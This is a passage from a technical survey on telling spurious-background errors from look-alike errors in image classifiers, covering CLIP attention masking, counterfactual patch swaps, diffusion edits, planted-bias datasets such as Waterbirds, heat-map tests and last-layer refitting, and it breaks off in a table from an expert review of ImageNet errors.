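The simplest edit keeps the object's pixels and paints over the rest. This leaves the object unchanged if its outline is accurate. But a fly on a plain grey rectangle is unlike anything in the training set, so the label may change because of the grey or the hard edge around the fly.

The opposite edit hides the object to test whether the background alone produces the label. Neuhaus and colleagues point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that a mask following the object's outline still shows its shape. A rectangle can conceal the shape, but it may also hide much of the background.

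A new scene looks more natural than a grey fill, but the classifier can associate it with other labels. A fly moved from a flower to a beach might get the label "crab", which would show that the background affects the label but not that the flower caused the first error. It's better to try several new scenes.

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, in *Concept Regions Matter*, hide regions without painting over them. They studied CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing its embedding with those of the class names. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works through attention, the set of weights that determine how much each patch in a vision transformer draws on the others. It has three steps:

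1. Group the patches by the similarity of their embeddings, so that petals tend to fall in one group and the insect in another.

2. For one group at a time, set the attention paid to its patches to zero in every layer. The final embedding then contains nothing from those patches.

3. Measure how far the picture's similarity to a class name falls, from $s$ to $s_k$ for group $k$, and convert the falls into shares:

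$$w_k = \frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)}$$

The shares computed for the predicted class show which regions supported the wrong answer. To explain a confusion between "bee" and "fly", an investigator should compare the falls for both classes.

### How often backgrounds cause CLIP's errors

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to sort errors by cause. A segmentation program outlined the foreground objects in each image. If the CCI map for the predicted class overlapped mainly with the background, they counted the error as background-driven. For the remaining errors, they gave GPT-4o, a language model, the names of the true and predicted classes and asked whether the two classes look alike. If so, they counted the error as a fine-grained confusion.

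They applied this to ImageNet and to CounterAnimals, a collection of animal photographs divided into an easy and a hard set to test whether CLIP depends on familiar backgrounds. They also built a benchmark, COVAR, from 50 ImageNet pictures in each of 33 classes. They used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 new settings, producing 33,000 pictures. They then made eleven altered versions of each picture, for example by flipping it, rotating it or making the object smaller, for a total of 396,000.

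The table gives percentages of the errors made by ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP. The last column is what remains after subtracting the other two.

| Pictures | Background-driven | Fine-grained confusion | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.1 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| CounterAnimals | 6.7 | 60.4 | 32.9 |
| COVAR, new backgrounds | 15.6 | 43.7 | 40.7 |
| COVAR, smaller objects | 33.9 | 23.7 | 42.4 |

CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy CounterAnimals pictures and 46.6% of the hard ones, but backgrounds drove similar shares of those errors, 6.23% and 7.26%. That amounts to background-driven errors on about 2.0% of the easy pictures and 3.4% of the hard ones. By this measure, backgrounds explain only about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point difference in error rate. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that a drop in accuracy on pictures with unusual backgrounds doesn't measure how much a model relies on backgrounds.

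The background-driven share probably underestimates learned-bias errors, for two reasons. First, the outlines deliberately include distracting objects such as a bucket, so if a bird gets the label "fire truck" because firemen are standing next to it, this counts as a foreground error. Second, GPT-4o received only the class names, so any foreground error between "fly" and "bee" would probably count as a fine-grained confusion, even if the insect in the photograph looked nothing like a bee.

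The third reason is that a CCI map shows what supported the wrong answer, so it can't show that a helpful background was missing. The COVAR figures suggest that this matters. The new backgrounds lowered accuracy by an average of 23.8 points, to 52.2%. About half of the errors on these pictures therefore appeared when the background changed, yet the method attributes only 15.6% of all the errors to the background. Either the editing model also altered the objects, or many objects became harder to recognise without their usual surroundings. In the second case, these would be learned-bias errors, like those on the dogs without snow.

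The drop also varied by class. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (birds that live along streams).

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 versions of CLIP and related models. With new backgrounds, 14% to 36% of the errors were background-driven and 34% to 55% were fine-grained confusions. With smaller objects, background-driven errors were more common than fine-grained confusions in 14 of the 18 models, so the results don't support the paper's description of fine-grained confusion as the main source of error throughout COVAR. This is relevant to insects, which often fill only a small part of a photograph.

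### Swapping in a region from another image

Replacing a background tests a cause that someone already suspects. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) instead search for the smallest change that would correct the label. They copy regions into the misclassified image from a second image that the network assigns to the correct class.

The copying takes place inside the network, on the lists of numbers that a convolutional layer computes for each patch. Let $z_i$ be the list for patch $i$ of the misclassified picture and $z'_j$ the list for patch $j$ of the second one. The edited lists are

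$$z^*_i = (1-a_i)\,z_i + a_i\,z'_{\pi(i)}$$

where $a_i$ is 1 for a replaced patch and 0 for any other, and $\pi(i)$ is the patch that replaces it. The aim is to change the label with as few replacements as possible. A 7 by 7 grid allows 2,401 single swaps. The method tries them all, keeps the one that most increases the probability of the desired class, and repeats this until the label changes.

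For a network that averages its patches before a linear head, the effect of a swap is easy to calculate. Replacing patch $i$ with patch $j$ changes the lead of the true class $t$ over the predicted class $p$ by

$$\frac{1}{P}\,(w_t-w_p)\cdot(z'_j-z_i)$$

where $P$ is the number of patches. The swap that increases this lead most removes the patch that most favours the wrong class and inserts the one that most favours the right class. If the removed patch shows petals and the inserted patch shows a fly's eyes, the petals were the strongest evidence for "bee". The network that Goyal and colleagues used for birds, VGG-16, has further layers after the grid, so the formula doesn't apply to it exactly.

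One of their examples is a red-winged blackbird that the network labelled "bronzed cowbird". The red spot on its wing was hard to see, and the method copied in a red spot from another blackbird. This suggests a look-alike error in which a core feature was missing from view. But as with adding a concept to an embedding, a red wing spot might raise the "red-winged blackbird" score for almost any dark bird.

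On the bird photographs, changing the label took 5.3 swaps on average when the desired class resembled the predicted one, and 7.4 when it was a random class. The swapped regions lay on the bird 97% of the time in both pictures. When Goyal and colleagues used a different picture of the same desired class, the first swap replaced the same patch 78% of the time, so the result doesn't depend too heavily on the choice of picture.

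All the other patches stay fixed, but the list copied for a wing may also describe some of the wing's surroundings. The edited patches may also form a combination that no real picture could contain. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The published composite pictures only illustrate the swaps, because the network classified the altered lists rather than the composites.

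Later methods keep the basic idea. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) draws replacements from several pictures. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) notes that earlier methods search every patch. To test whether the flower caused an error, an investigator could restrict the search to patches outside the insect and take replacements from a photograph of a correctly labelled fly on a leaf.

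### Editing with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from noise and removing a little at a time. It can also edit a photograph by adding noise and then removing it while the classifier's gradient pushes the result towards another class. The edited picture usually looks realistic, but the model may redraw any part of it. *CoLa-DCE* (Motzkus, Hellert and Schmid, 2024) gives the example of a hen, where the head, the feathers and the floor could all change at once, leaving the viewer unsure which change mattered.

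Their method restricts the classifier's influence by using the gradient from only some of the channels (the separate entries computed at each position) in a chosen layer. It selects the channels whose change would most favour the desired class, and can also limit each channel to the positions where it matters most.

One of the edited pictures showed a brambling, a kind of finch, that VGG-16 had labelled "junco", a small sparrow. To change the label to "brambling", the method gave the bird an orange chest, a grey-blue head and slightly different feathers. These changes were to the bird itself, which suggests a look-alike error. Motzkus and colleagues describe the photograph as a rare case of its class, so a lack of similar training pictures may also have contributed.

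When edits were restricted to 20 channels, the edited picture got the desired label 82% to 85% of the time in three networks, compared with 92% to 96% without the restriction. In two of the three networks, the restricted edits changed pixel values by about 12% more in total, even though they were meant to change fewer features.

Some labels may also change because of details that no viewer would notice, as in adversarial examples. Motzkus and colleagues lift the restriction for the last 50 steps, and report that this makes the classifier give the desired label more often without visibly changing the content. They consider an adversarial effect unlikely, because the diffusion model and the classifier would both have to respond to the same hidden pattern, but they acknowledge that two models trained on the same data could learn the same shortcuts.

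Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and Sadlej (2024), in *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint*, gain more control over edits by allowing changes only inside a region chosen in advance, which a user can draw by hand. For the fly on the flower, one run could change only the flower and another only the insect. Success in the first run wouldn't prove that the flower caused the error, because the diffusion model might paint a second fly among the petals.

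*LANCE* (2023) uses a language model to alter a picture's caption, then a diffusion model to edit the picture to match. The classifier doesn't guide the edit, so changing "a fly on a flower" to "a fly on a leaf" would test the flower's effect without searching for whatever changes the score. However, the diffusion model may also alter the fly's pose, size or markings.

### Showing the cue without the object

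Showing that a cue can produce a label by itself is easier, because ordinary photographs are enough. Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if the network predicts the class when the picture contains the feature but not the object. Their collection of such pictures, Spurious ImageNet, has 75 photographs for each of 100 features.

To find the features, they multiplied each entry of an embedding by its weight for a class, then looked for the main ways in which these products varied across the class's training images. This divides the class score into components that add up exactly:

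$$s_c = \sum_l \alpha_l + \text{constant}$$

For "hummingbird", one component corresponded to bird feeders, which were visible in about 15% of the training images. One person inspected ten components per class, and a second person checked the ones marked as spurious. They identified 322 such components in 233 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues then searched a collection of nine million photographs for pictures that had high values of $\alpha_l$ but did not contain the object.

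They measured each network's reliance on a cue by comparing real pictures of the class with pictures of the cue alone. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a random picture of the class gets a higher probability for that class than a random picture of the cue. A network that didn't rely on the cue should score close to 1, and a score of 0.5 would mean that it ranked the two kinds of picture no better than chance. The ResNet-50 used to find the cues averaged 0.630. Other networks trained only on ImageNet scored between 0.651 and 0.882, and networks pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored between 0.893 and 0.921.

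These scores don't measure how often a feeder makes a network predict "hummingbird", because Neuhaus and colleagues kept only pictures that at least two of four networks had misclassified in this way. The first ResNet-50 was one of the four, which probably lowered its score. But selection can't fully explain the result, because networks outside the four also scored well below 1.

The pictures in this test are different photographs, so nothing is held fixed between them. The cue may also be broader than its name suggests. Many of the pictures found for the feeder component showed red flowers, which parts of the feeders imitate. And a cue that produces the label by itself might have had little effect in a picture that also shows an object. Pictures of bees on feeders that were labelled "hummingbird" are more informative about this, because the feeder seems to have outweighed a visible bee.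 Fountains may have been labelled "fireboat" for a similar reason, since water jets appear more often in training pictures of fireboats.

Conversely, a flower that makes "bee" only slightly more likely would fail this test, but it could still cause the classifier to mislabel a faintly banded hoverfly as a bee.

### Generating many images from a description

Wiles and colleagues tested suspected causes on generated pictures. They asked an image generator for "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" until a ResNet-50 had labelled 20 of the pictures "bee". A captioning model described the misclassified pictures, and the researchers shortened its description to the part that mattered most, "it is on a flower". They added this phrase to the prompt, generated new pictures, and counted the errors again. They counted an error only if the network's top three classes included neither the true class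 nor a close relative.

| Network | "Bee" for a fly | "Bee" for a fly on a flower | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0014% | 0.72% | 497 times |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/32 | 0.0002% | 0.0228% | 114 times |
| Vision transformer ViT-B/8 | 0.0002% | 0.0027% | 13.5 times |

The first increase is clearly large, but its exact size is uncertain because each rate is based on 20 errors. By a rough calculation, the true figure could be between about 270 and 920. Even when the flies were on flowers, the classifier labeled less than 1% of them "bee", so a flower was rarely enough by itself to cause the error.

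This test keeps only the wording of the request fixed, so asking for a flower may also change the fly's size, angle or species. Hoverflies look like bees and visit flowers, so the generator may draw more of them when the request mentions a flower, which could explain part of the increase. The generator might also draw an actual bee. In a check of 2,000 pictures covering 200 classes, 3.95% didn't show the requested class, which is higher than the 0.72% error rate. It would therefore be important to look at the 20 fly-on-flower pictures that the network labelled "bee".

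The classifier also made more errors on other generators' images when they included flowers, but the size of the increase varied. With DALL·E 2, the number of flies labelled "bee" rose from 0 to 9 out of 30. With Stable Diffusion, errors on flies rose only from 1 to 2.

Wiles and colleagues also searched the web for real photographs. The network labelled 2 of 30 photographs of flies on flowers "bee", and none of 30 ordinary fly photographs. This fits the results from generated images but is weak evidence, because if flowers made no difference, two errors would both fall in the flower group about a quarter of the time.

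They applied the same method to 36 other pairs of classes, this time counting an error whenever the top answer was wrong and not a close relative of the true class. Some of the results were:

| True class | Predicted class | Added description | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep | Snowplow | Parked in the snow | 0.30% | 17.86% |
| Sea anemone | Daisy | Yellow and white, blurred background | 0.32% | 1.33% |
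| Envelope | Ping-pong ball | White with a red dot | 1.04% | 75% |
| Robin | Hummingbird | Flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% |

The jeep and the sea anemone started at almost the same rate, and both rates rose, but the descriptions differ in a useful way. Snow is part of the jeep's surroundings, which points to a spurious cue. Yellow and white are colours of the anemone itself and also of a daisy, which points to a look-alike error. Wiles and colleagues also interpret the two cases this way.

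A larger increase does not mean that the error comes from a learned bias. The envelope's rate rose to 75% because of a description of the envelope itself. The robin had the largest relative increase, more than 2,000-fold, and its description is of what the bird is doing. If the training pictures showed hummingbirds in flight and robins mostly on the ground, the robin error would come from a bias learned from too few pictures of flying robins, even though the description mentions no background.

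The descriptions can mislead too. The anemone's description includes "blurred background", so the colours may not explain the whole increase. Some jeeps carry snowplough blades, so a generator asked for a jeep in the snow might add a blade. Wiles and colleagues also note that some causes are hard to put into words. The new pictures may then lack whatever caused the original error.

They checked all 36 pairs on real photographs, using up to 100 search results per description and five ResNet-50s. In six pairs, the error occurred with the plain description and was more common with the longer one. For robins labelled "hummingbird", the rate rose from 1.10% to 10.31%. The jeep was also among the six, with a rate of 5.84% for the plain description. The other 30 pairs, including the anemone and the daisy, produced no such errors with either description. This doesn't refute the result from generated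 images, because a sample of at most 100 photographs could easily miss an error that occurs about 1% of the time.

### From a group of images back to the one error

The more a feature raises the error rate, the more likely it is to have caused any given error in the group. If the generated images of flies with and without flowers were otherwise alike, removing the flowers would lower the ResNet-50's error rate from 0.72% to 0.0014%, so at most about one in 500 of the errors would remain. For the sea anemone, the same calculation (0.32 divided by 1.33) suggests that up to 24% of the errors might have occurred without the added description.

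Results from a group of images apply to a particular photograph only if the group resembles it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the network labels 10% of hoverflies "bee" when they are on walls or leaves and 15% when they are on flowers. Up to two-thirds of the errors on flowers might then have happened even without the flowers. Someone who used the figures for ordinary flies instead would be far too confident that the flower caused a hoverfly's label. The group should therefore match the photograph in the kind of fly, its size and the camera angle.

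Testing a group of similar images, even a well-matched one, gives only a probability. To test what caused a particular error, the investigator has to change the misclassified photograph itself. For the fly on the flower, the investigator could keep the insect's pixels and replace the flower with a leaf, bark or a wall. As a control, the investigator should use the same editing program to replace the flower with another of the same kind. If the label changes to "fly" with every new surface but stays "bee" with the new flower, the original flower very likely contributed to the error. If the new flower also changes the label, the editing itself may be responsible.

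In one example from COVAR, CLIP correctly classified a barn spider in one setting but labelled it "crab" on a beach, and the CCI map for "crab" highlighted the beach. In another, CLIP recognised an elephant on a railway track but labelled it "freight car" when the elephant was smaller and more of the scene was visible. In both cases, the map and the change of label suggest that the background caused the error. However, the spider's background came from an image-editing model, which may also have altered the spider, so it would be worth pasting the original spider onto the beach and classifying the picture again.

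## Tests on models trained with a known bias

If a test suggests that the flower in an image caused a network to mislabel a fly, researchers usually can't check this, because nobody knows what an ordinary network has learned about flowers. Deliberately training a network with a bias comes closest to providing a known answer, because the researchers choose the cue and know in advance what a correct diagnosis should find.

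Researchers who train a network with a known bias still have to confirm that it learned the cue. Even then, they know what is wrong with the network but not what caused each error, as with the elephants without a building in the tests of concept explanations.

### The usual set-ups

The best-known dataset is Waterbirds, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds, and the classifier has to tell the two kinds of bird apart. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reports 3,498 and 1,057 training pictures in the two groups whose backgrounds match the bird, but only 184 and 56 in the two mismatched groups. A network could therefore classify 95% of the training pictures correctly from the background alone.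 Because average accuracy can hide this reliance on the background, researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy in whichever group the network does worst.

Other researchers show each kind of animal in only one setting, or add a mark such as a hospital tag to the images in one class. In the Dominoes datasets, each image combines two smaller ones, such as a handwritten 0 or 1 above a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit is an easily learned cue.

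### Heat maps and a planted background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to distinguish birds from dogs, using images in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. When they showed it the backgrounds alone, it gave the label paired with that background 97% of the time, so it had learned to use the background.

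They then tested 15 methods of making heat maps, which score each pixel by its contribution to the prediction. They compared the maps with two ideal ones, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The first ideal map gave all the weight to the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it and the other two below 0.08, so most of the methods did highlight the planted background. The second ideal map gave the background the weights it had in the network's own heat map when no animal was present, and every method scored between 0.78 and 0.98. This comparison is lenient because the same method produced both maps.

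Heat maps were much less useful for finding wrong training labels. Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the labels, then compared each mislabelled picture's map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was 0.73 to 0.99. The network's accuracy on the training set was only 93.2%, so it probably failed to learn many of the wrong labels, which may explain some of the similarity. A small test of influence functions was more promising. The researchers ranked training images by how much each one affected its own loss, and had to check an average of 11% of the training set to find a mislabelled picture.

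Some heat maps also barely depend on the last layers of the network. When the researchers randomized the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16, several methods, including one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, produced nearly the same maps. Such maps can't explain why the head scored "bee" higher than "fly".

In another test, 54 people rated dog-breed classifiers from 1 ("definitely not" ready for sale) to 5 ("definitely"), using the predictions and one of three kinds of heat map. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 for a normal classifier, and 2, 2 and 3 for one trained on pictures with planted backgrounds. Most participants noticed that the maps for the biased classifier highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its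 predictions were wrong.

### When the user doesn't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations can reveal a cue that the user doesn't already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each biased training set, one class $j$ had a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes:

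$$\text{spurious score} = P(\text{prediction with cue} = j \mid \text{prediction without cue} \neq j)$$

They counted a network as biased if the score was above 0.85 and as normal if it was below 0.1 for every cue and class. The table gives the similarity between heat maps, as a range over four methods and the three kinds of picture:

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Biased network on pictures with the cue, against an ideal map of the cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
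| Normal network on pictures with the cue, against the same ideal map | 0.41–0.81 | not reported |
| Biased against normal network, pictures with the cue | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| Biased against normal network, pictures without the cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |

The maps highlighted the tag and the stripes fairly well but largely missed the blur, whose location the researchers knew exactly. However, an appendix table for the hand X-rays gives much higher values for the blur (0.49 to 0.92) in what appears to be the same comparison, so the size of this failure is uncertain.

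The maps also gave false alarms. On the dog photographs, the simplest method's maps matched the ideal map of the tag slightly better for a normal network (0.76) than for a biased one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that the network relied on it.

The last row of the table represents a user who has only ordinary pictures, without the cue. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert this user to the bias. But for three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.22 to 0.42, which is weak by their own standard, so the maps differed between the two networks. Comparing two normal networks with different random starts would show whether the bias caused that difference.

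They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a step along a concept direction. It detected the tag and the stripes when the user included them among the concepts, but missed the blur even when it was included. When the user tested only ordinary concepts, such as the bones of the hand, the TCAV scores of the biased and normal networks didn't differ significantly.

Rankings of training images did better on the blur. When the test picture contained any of the three cues, biased networks ranked more training images with that cue near the top. But the user has to choose such a test picture and then notice what the training images share. Biased networks also did better than normal ones on the identical-class test (here scored against the true class), so a user who relied on that test might trust the biased network more.

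In a second user study, 200 people rated classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers told some of them about possible spurious cues. The median ratings were:

| Shown to participants | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Biased, not told | Biased, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Top-ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

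Only participants who had been warned about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the biased classifier. Among participants who had not been warned, heat maps and TCAV scores lowered the median rating to 3, so they may have had doubts, but not enough to reject it.

Someone investigating a single error sometimes has an easier task than these participants. The photograph of the fly contains the flower, so a heat map or a ranking might point to it. An error caused by a missing cue, such as a dog misclassified because the photograph has no snow, is more like the last row of the table, and the investigator would probably have to guess the cue first.

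### Whether the information is there at all

People may miss a bias that an explanation contains, so Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human user with a trained classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 biased and 100 normal networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to recognise which kind an explanation came from, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind, where guessing would be right half the time.

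When the bias involved a small square in the corner of the picture, the classifier was right 79.9% of the time using heat maps, 88.7% using influential training images and 71.5% using concept scores. Even for pictures that neither contained the square nor belonged to the affected class, it was right 86.0% of the time using influential training images, compared with 59.0% using heat maps.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain information about a bias that people can't see. This doesn't yet help someone who suspects one network of bias but has no collection of biased and normal networks to compare it with. The classifier's training examples also came from networks with the same cue, so this wasn't really a test with an unknown cue.

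Their criticism of the similarity measures is more directly useful. They made artificial heat maps that were either perfect or pure noise, and compared the maps of a biased network with the ideal map. The perfect maps scored 1.000 and the noise scored 0.965, so a high similarity doesn't always mean that the maps are informative.

### Refitting the head

If a network's answers follow the background, its embedding may still describe the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, starting from weights it had learned on ImageNet. They then measured worst-group accuracy, in per cent, on test pictures with backgrounds and on the same birds against plain grey:

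| Training pictures | Tested with backgrounds | Tested on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| All birds on grey | 75.2 | 95.5 |

Even the network that never saw a mismatched bird in training recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the other networks did. Its embedding must have contained the core features, though the background usually outweighed them. The class scores for a picture were also close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone, much as in the invented fly and bee examples.

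The network in the last row was trained on grey pictures, so it could not have learned from them that waterbirds go with water. Yet backgrounds reduced its accuracy by 20 points, about as much as for the network trained on 95% matching backgrounds. Unfamiliar clutter or associations from ImageNet can therefore cause a similar drop.

Kirichenko and colleagues then kept the embedding fixed and replaced only the head. From held-out pictures, they kept all of the smallest group and sampled the same number from each other group. They fitted a new linear head to these pictures' embeddings, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and averaged the weights over ten samples. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which only 1% show blond men, worst-group accuracy for recognising blond hair rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average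 accuracy, weighted by how common each group was in training, fell by about 4 points on both datasets because the new head no longer benefited from a cue that was usually right.

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, offer an explanation of why refitting the head works. In small networks trained on artificial data, some units learned the cue and others learned the core feature. Refitting the head mainly reduced the weights on the cue's units. The cue stayed in the embedding even after the network had learned the core feature well.

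Information about the bird and the background isn't always so neatly separated. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used embeddings from networks that had never been trained on Waterbirds. With ResNet-50, worst-group accuracy was 60.2% for a head fitted to the biased training set and 82.9% for one fitted to pictures with balanced backgrounds. Keeping only the 100 entries that responded most to the bird rather than the background raised the biased head's accuracy to 67.7%. A linear transformation that separated bird from background information, followed by further selection, raised it to 81.7%. For DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, removing individual entries didn't help.

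### Testing one error: head or embedding?

The same procedure can help to explain a single error. For the fly on the flower, an investigator would:

1. Collect held-out pictures of bees and flies, with equal numbers of each on flowers and on other backgrounds, and leave out the misclassified picture.

2. Fit a new head to their embeddings and classify the fly again.

3. Fit a control head to the same number of held-out pictures, but with flowers as common in each class as they were in the original training set.

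4. Repeat both fits with several random samples, and record the gap between "bee" and "fly" each time.

Kirichenko and colleagues got clearly worse results when they trained the new head on the original training set instead of held-out pictures. One reason may be neural collapse, in which the embeddings of a class's training pictures become nearly identical. If all training pictures of bees had the same embedding, changing the share of bees on flowers would not affect what the new head learns.

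In the earlier example with two entries (body, flower), the original head gave a gap of +0.3 to both the fly on the flower (0.4, 1.0) and the hoverfly on the wall (0.9, 0). Suppose the balanced head ignores flowers and computes the gap as 2 × body − 1.2. The fly's gap becomes −0.4, so its label changes to "fly". The hoverfly's gap becomes +0.6, so it is still labeled "bee".

If the balanced head corrects the error and the control head doesn't, the embedding contained enough information for the right answer, and the original head probably gave the flower too much weight. If both heads correct it, the correction didn't depend on balancing the backgrounds. The original training set may have contained wrong labels, or the picture may have been close to the decision boundary.

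If neither head corrects the misclassification, the embedding may lack the details that distinguish this fly from a bee, because the network never learned them or because the picture is too blurred to show them. The investigator may also have balanced the wrong cue or used too few pictures.

A fault in the head isn't always a learned-bias error. If the balanced set contained many more hoverflies than the control set, the new head might learn to give more weight to eyes and antennae. It would then classify the hoverfly correctly too, even though that mistake was a look-alike error. The two sets should therefore differ only in how often the suspected cue appears.

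Even with a strong planted bias, some errors won't depend on the cue. The network trained on 95% matching backgrounds had a worst-group error rate of 26.2% with backgrounds and 6.3% on grey. Roughly a quarter of the errors made with backgrounds might therefore have happened without them, though the comparison is approximate because the worst group may differ between the two tests.

### When the embedding doesn't hold the core features

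Refitting the head can't recover information that the embedding lacks. In the Dominoes experiments of Kirichenko and colleagues, each picture had a digit in the top half and the object to be classified in the bottom half. When the top digit predicted the training label perfectly, the networks got every picture in the worst group wrong. A new head could still recover the core feature if the bottom half showed a digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a car or truck, which is much harder to learn. When the top digit matched the label only 99% or 95% of the time, a new head could recover the vehicle too.

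Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023), in *Freeze then Train*, show that noise matters as well. In their model, the core feature predicts the label with random errors of variance $\eta_{\text{core}}^2$, and the cue reflects the label with random errors of variance $\eta_{\text{cue}}^2$. A network that minimises its training loss gives the core feature the share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2+\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}$$

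and gives the cue the rest. If the cue's variance is four times that of the core feature, the core feature gets 80% of the weight. If the two are reversed, it gets 20%. A new head then has to scale up a feature that is mostly cue, which also scales up the cue's irrelevant variation.

For a simple linear network with unlimited data, Ye and colleagues prove that if the core feature is less noisy than the cue, long training followed by refitting brings the error to at most

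$$1 + \frac{\eta_{\text{core}}^2}{\eta_{\text{cue}}^2}$$

times the lowest possible value. If the core feature is noisier, the error can stay far above that value. In their Dominoes experiments, training in this second situation left the embedding less useful for refitting than it had been after ImageNet training alone.

Waterbirds is an easy case, because the bird always determines the label, while the background doesn't match the label in 5% of images. A dataset with many mislabelled insects, in which nearly every picture labelled "bee" has a flower, would be much harder. Refitting the head might then fail to correct the misclassification of a fly on a flower, even though the flower caused it.

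When training labels are wrong, a network's hidden layers can also hold better information than its answers suggest. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained networks on datasets after randomly replacing many of the labels. As the networks memorised the wrong labels, their accuracy on new pictures peaked early and then fell. A separate classifier built from a hidden layer using the same corrupted labels usually lost much less accuracy. In many cases, using a simple linear classifier to edit the last layer's weights improved the network's answers without further training.

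Their results also show why such tests need a baseline. Before any training, the networks' answers were no better than chance, but classifiers built from their hidden layers scored well above chance. A successful refit therefore doesn't prove that the network learned the relevant feature during training. To check whether it did, an investigator can refit a head on the version of the network from before it was trained on the insects.

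### From planted cues to ordinary biases

Most planted cues are stronger than many natural ones. In Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. The biased networks in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues changed their answer at least 85% of the time when the cue was added. But bird feeders appeared in only about 15% of ImageNet's hummingbird pictures. Qiu and colleagues found that a cue hardly slowed the learning of the core feature until the cue's correlation with the label passed a threshold. Weak cues may therefore leave the core features intact, which would favour refitting the head. However, their effect on any one picture may also be too small to detect reliably.

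Kirichenko and colleagues also tested refitting on natural biases, using nine broad classes and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. With a head fitted to ordinary pictures, accuracy was 92% for objects on black backgrounds and 86% for objects on randomly swapped backgrounds. Refitting the head on pictures with swapped backgrounds improved both figures and reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures only slightly.

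Texture bias was harder to correct by refitting only the head. When a picture's shape and texture suggested different classes, ResNet-50 predicted the shape's class 21.4% of the time. Refitting the head on pictures without their original textures raised this to 34.0%, while retraining the whole network on them raised it to 81.4%. Much of the bias seems to lie in the embedding, so a single-error test that refits only the head could miss it.

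Mixed biases also make it harder to build a balanced set. With two classes and one cue that is either present or absent, there are four groups to balance. Each further cue doubles that number, so five cues give 64 groups, and some, such as bees on snow at night, may have no pictures. An investigator could balance one cue at a time, but an error that either of two cues can cause would remain after each refit.

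## What inspected errors turned out to be, in benchmarks and in use

Planted biases show whether a test can find a known cue, but not how often such cues cause ordinary errors. That frequency determines how plausible each explanation is before anyone runs a test. The best figures come from ImageNet, where experts reviewed classifiers' apparent errors one by one and found that many weren't errors.

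### An expert review of every remaining error

In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed the errors that ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, made on 20,000 ImageNet pictures. An earlier panel had listed several correct labels for many of these pictures, and an answer counted as correct if it matched any of them. The model still made 676 apparent errors, which five reviewers examined using class definitions, other pictures of each class and web searches.

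In 298 cases (44%), the model's answer was correct or debatable, or the recorded label was faulty. One picture labelled "bee", which the model had called "fly", showed a bee fly, a fly that resembles a bee. The reviewers sorted the other 378 errors into four categories:

| Category | How the reviewers recognised it | Share of the 378 errors | Share of all 676 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained confusion | The true and predicted classes are similar, such as two dog breeds | 64.0% | 35.8% |
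| Fine-grained, with no class for the object | The model named the closest class it had, such as "hamster" for a chinchilla | 14.3% | 8.0% |
| Spurious correlation | The predicted object is absent and the surroundings may explain the answer, or the predicted class is unlike the true one | 13.8% | 7.7% |
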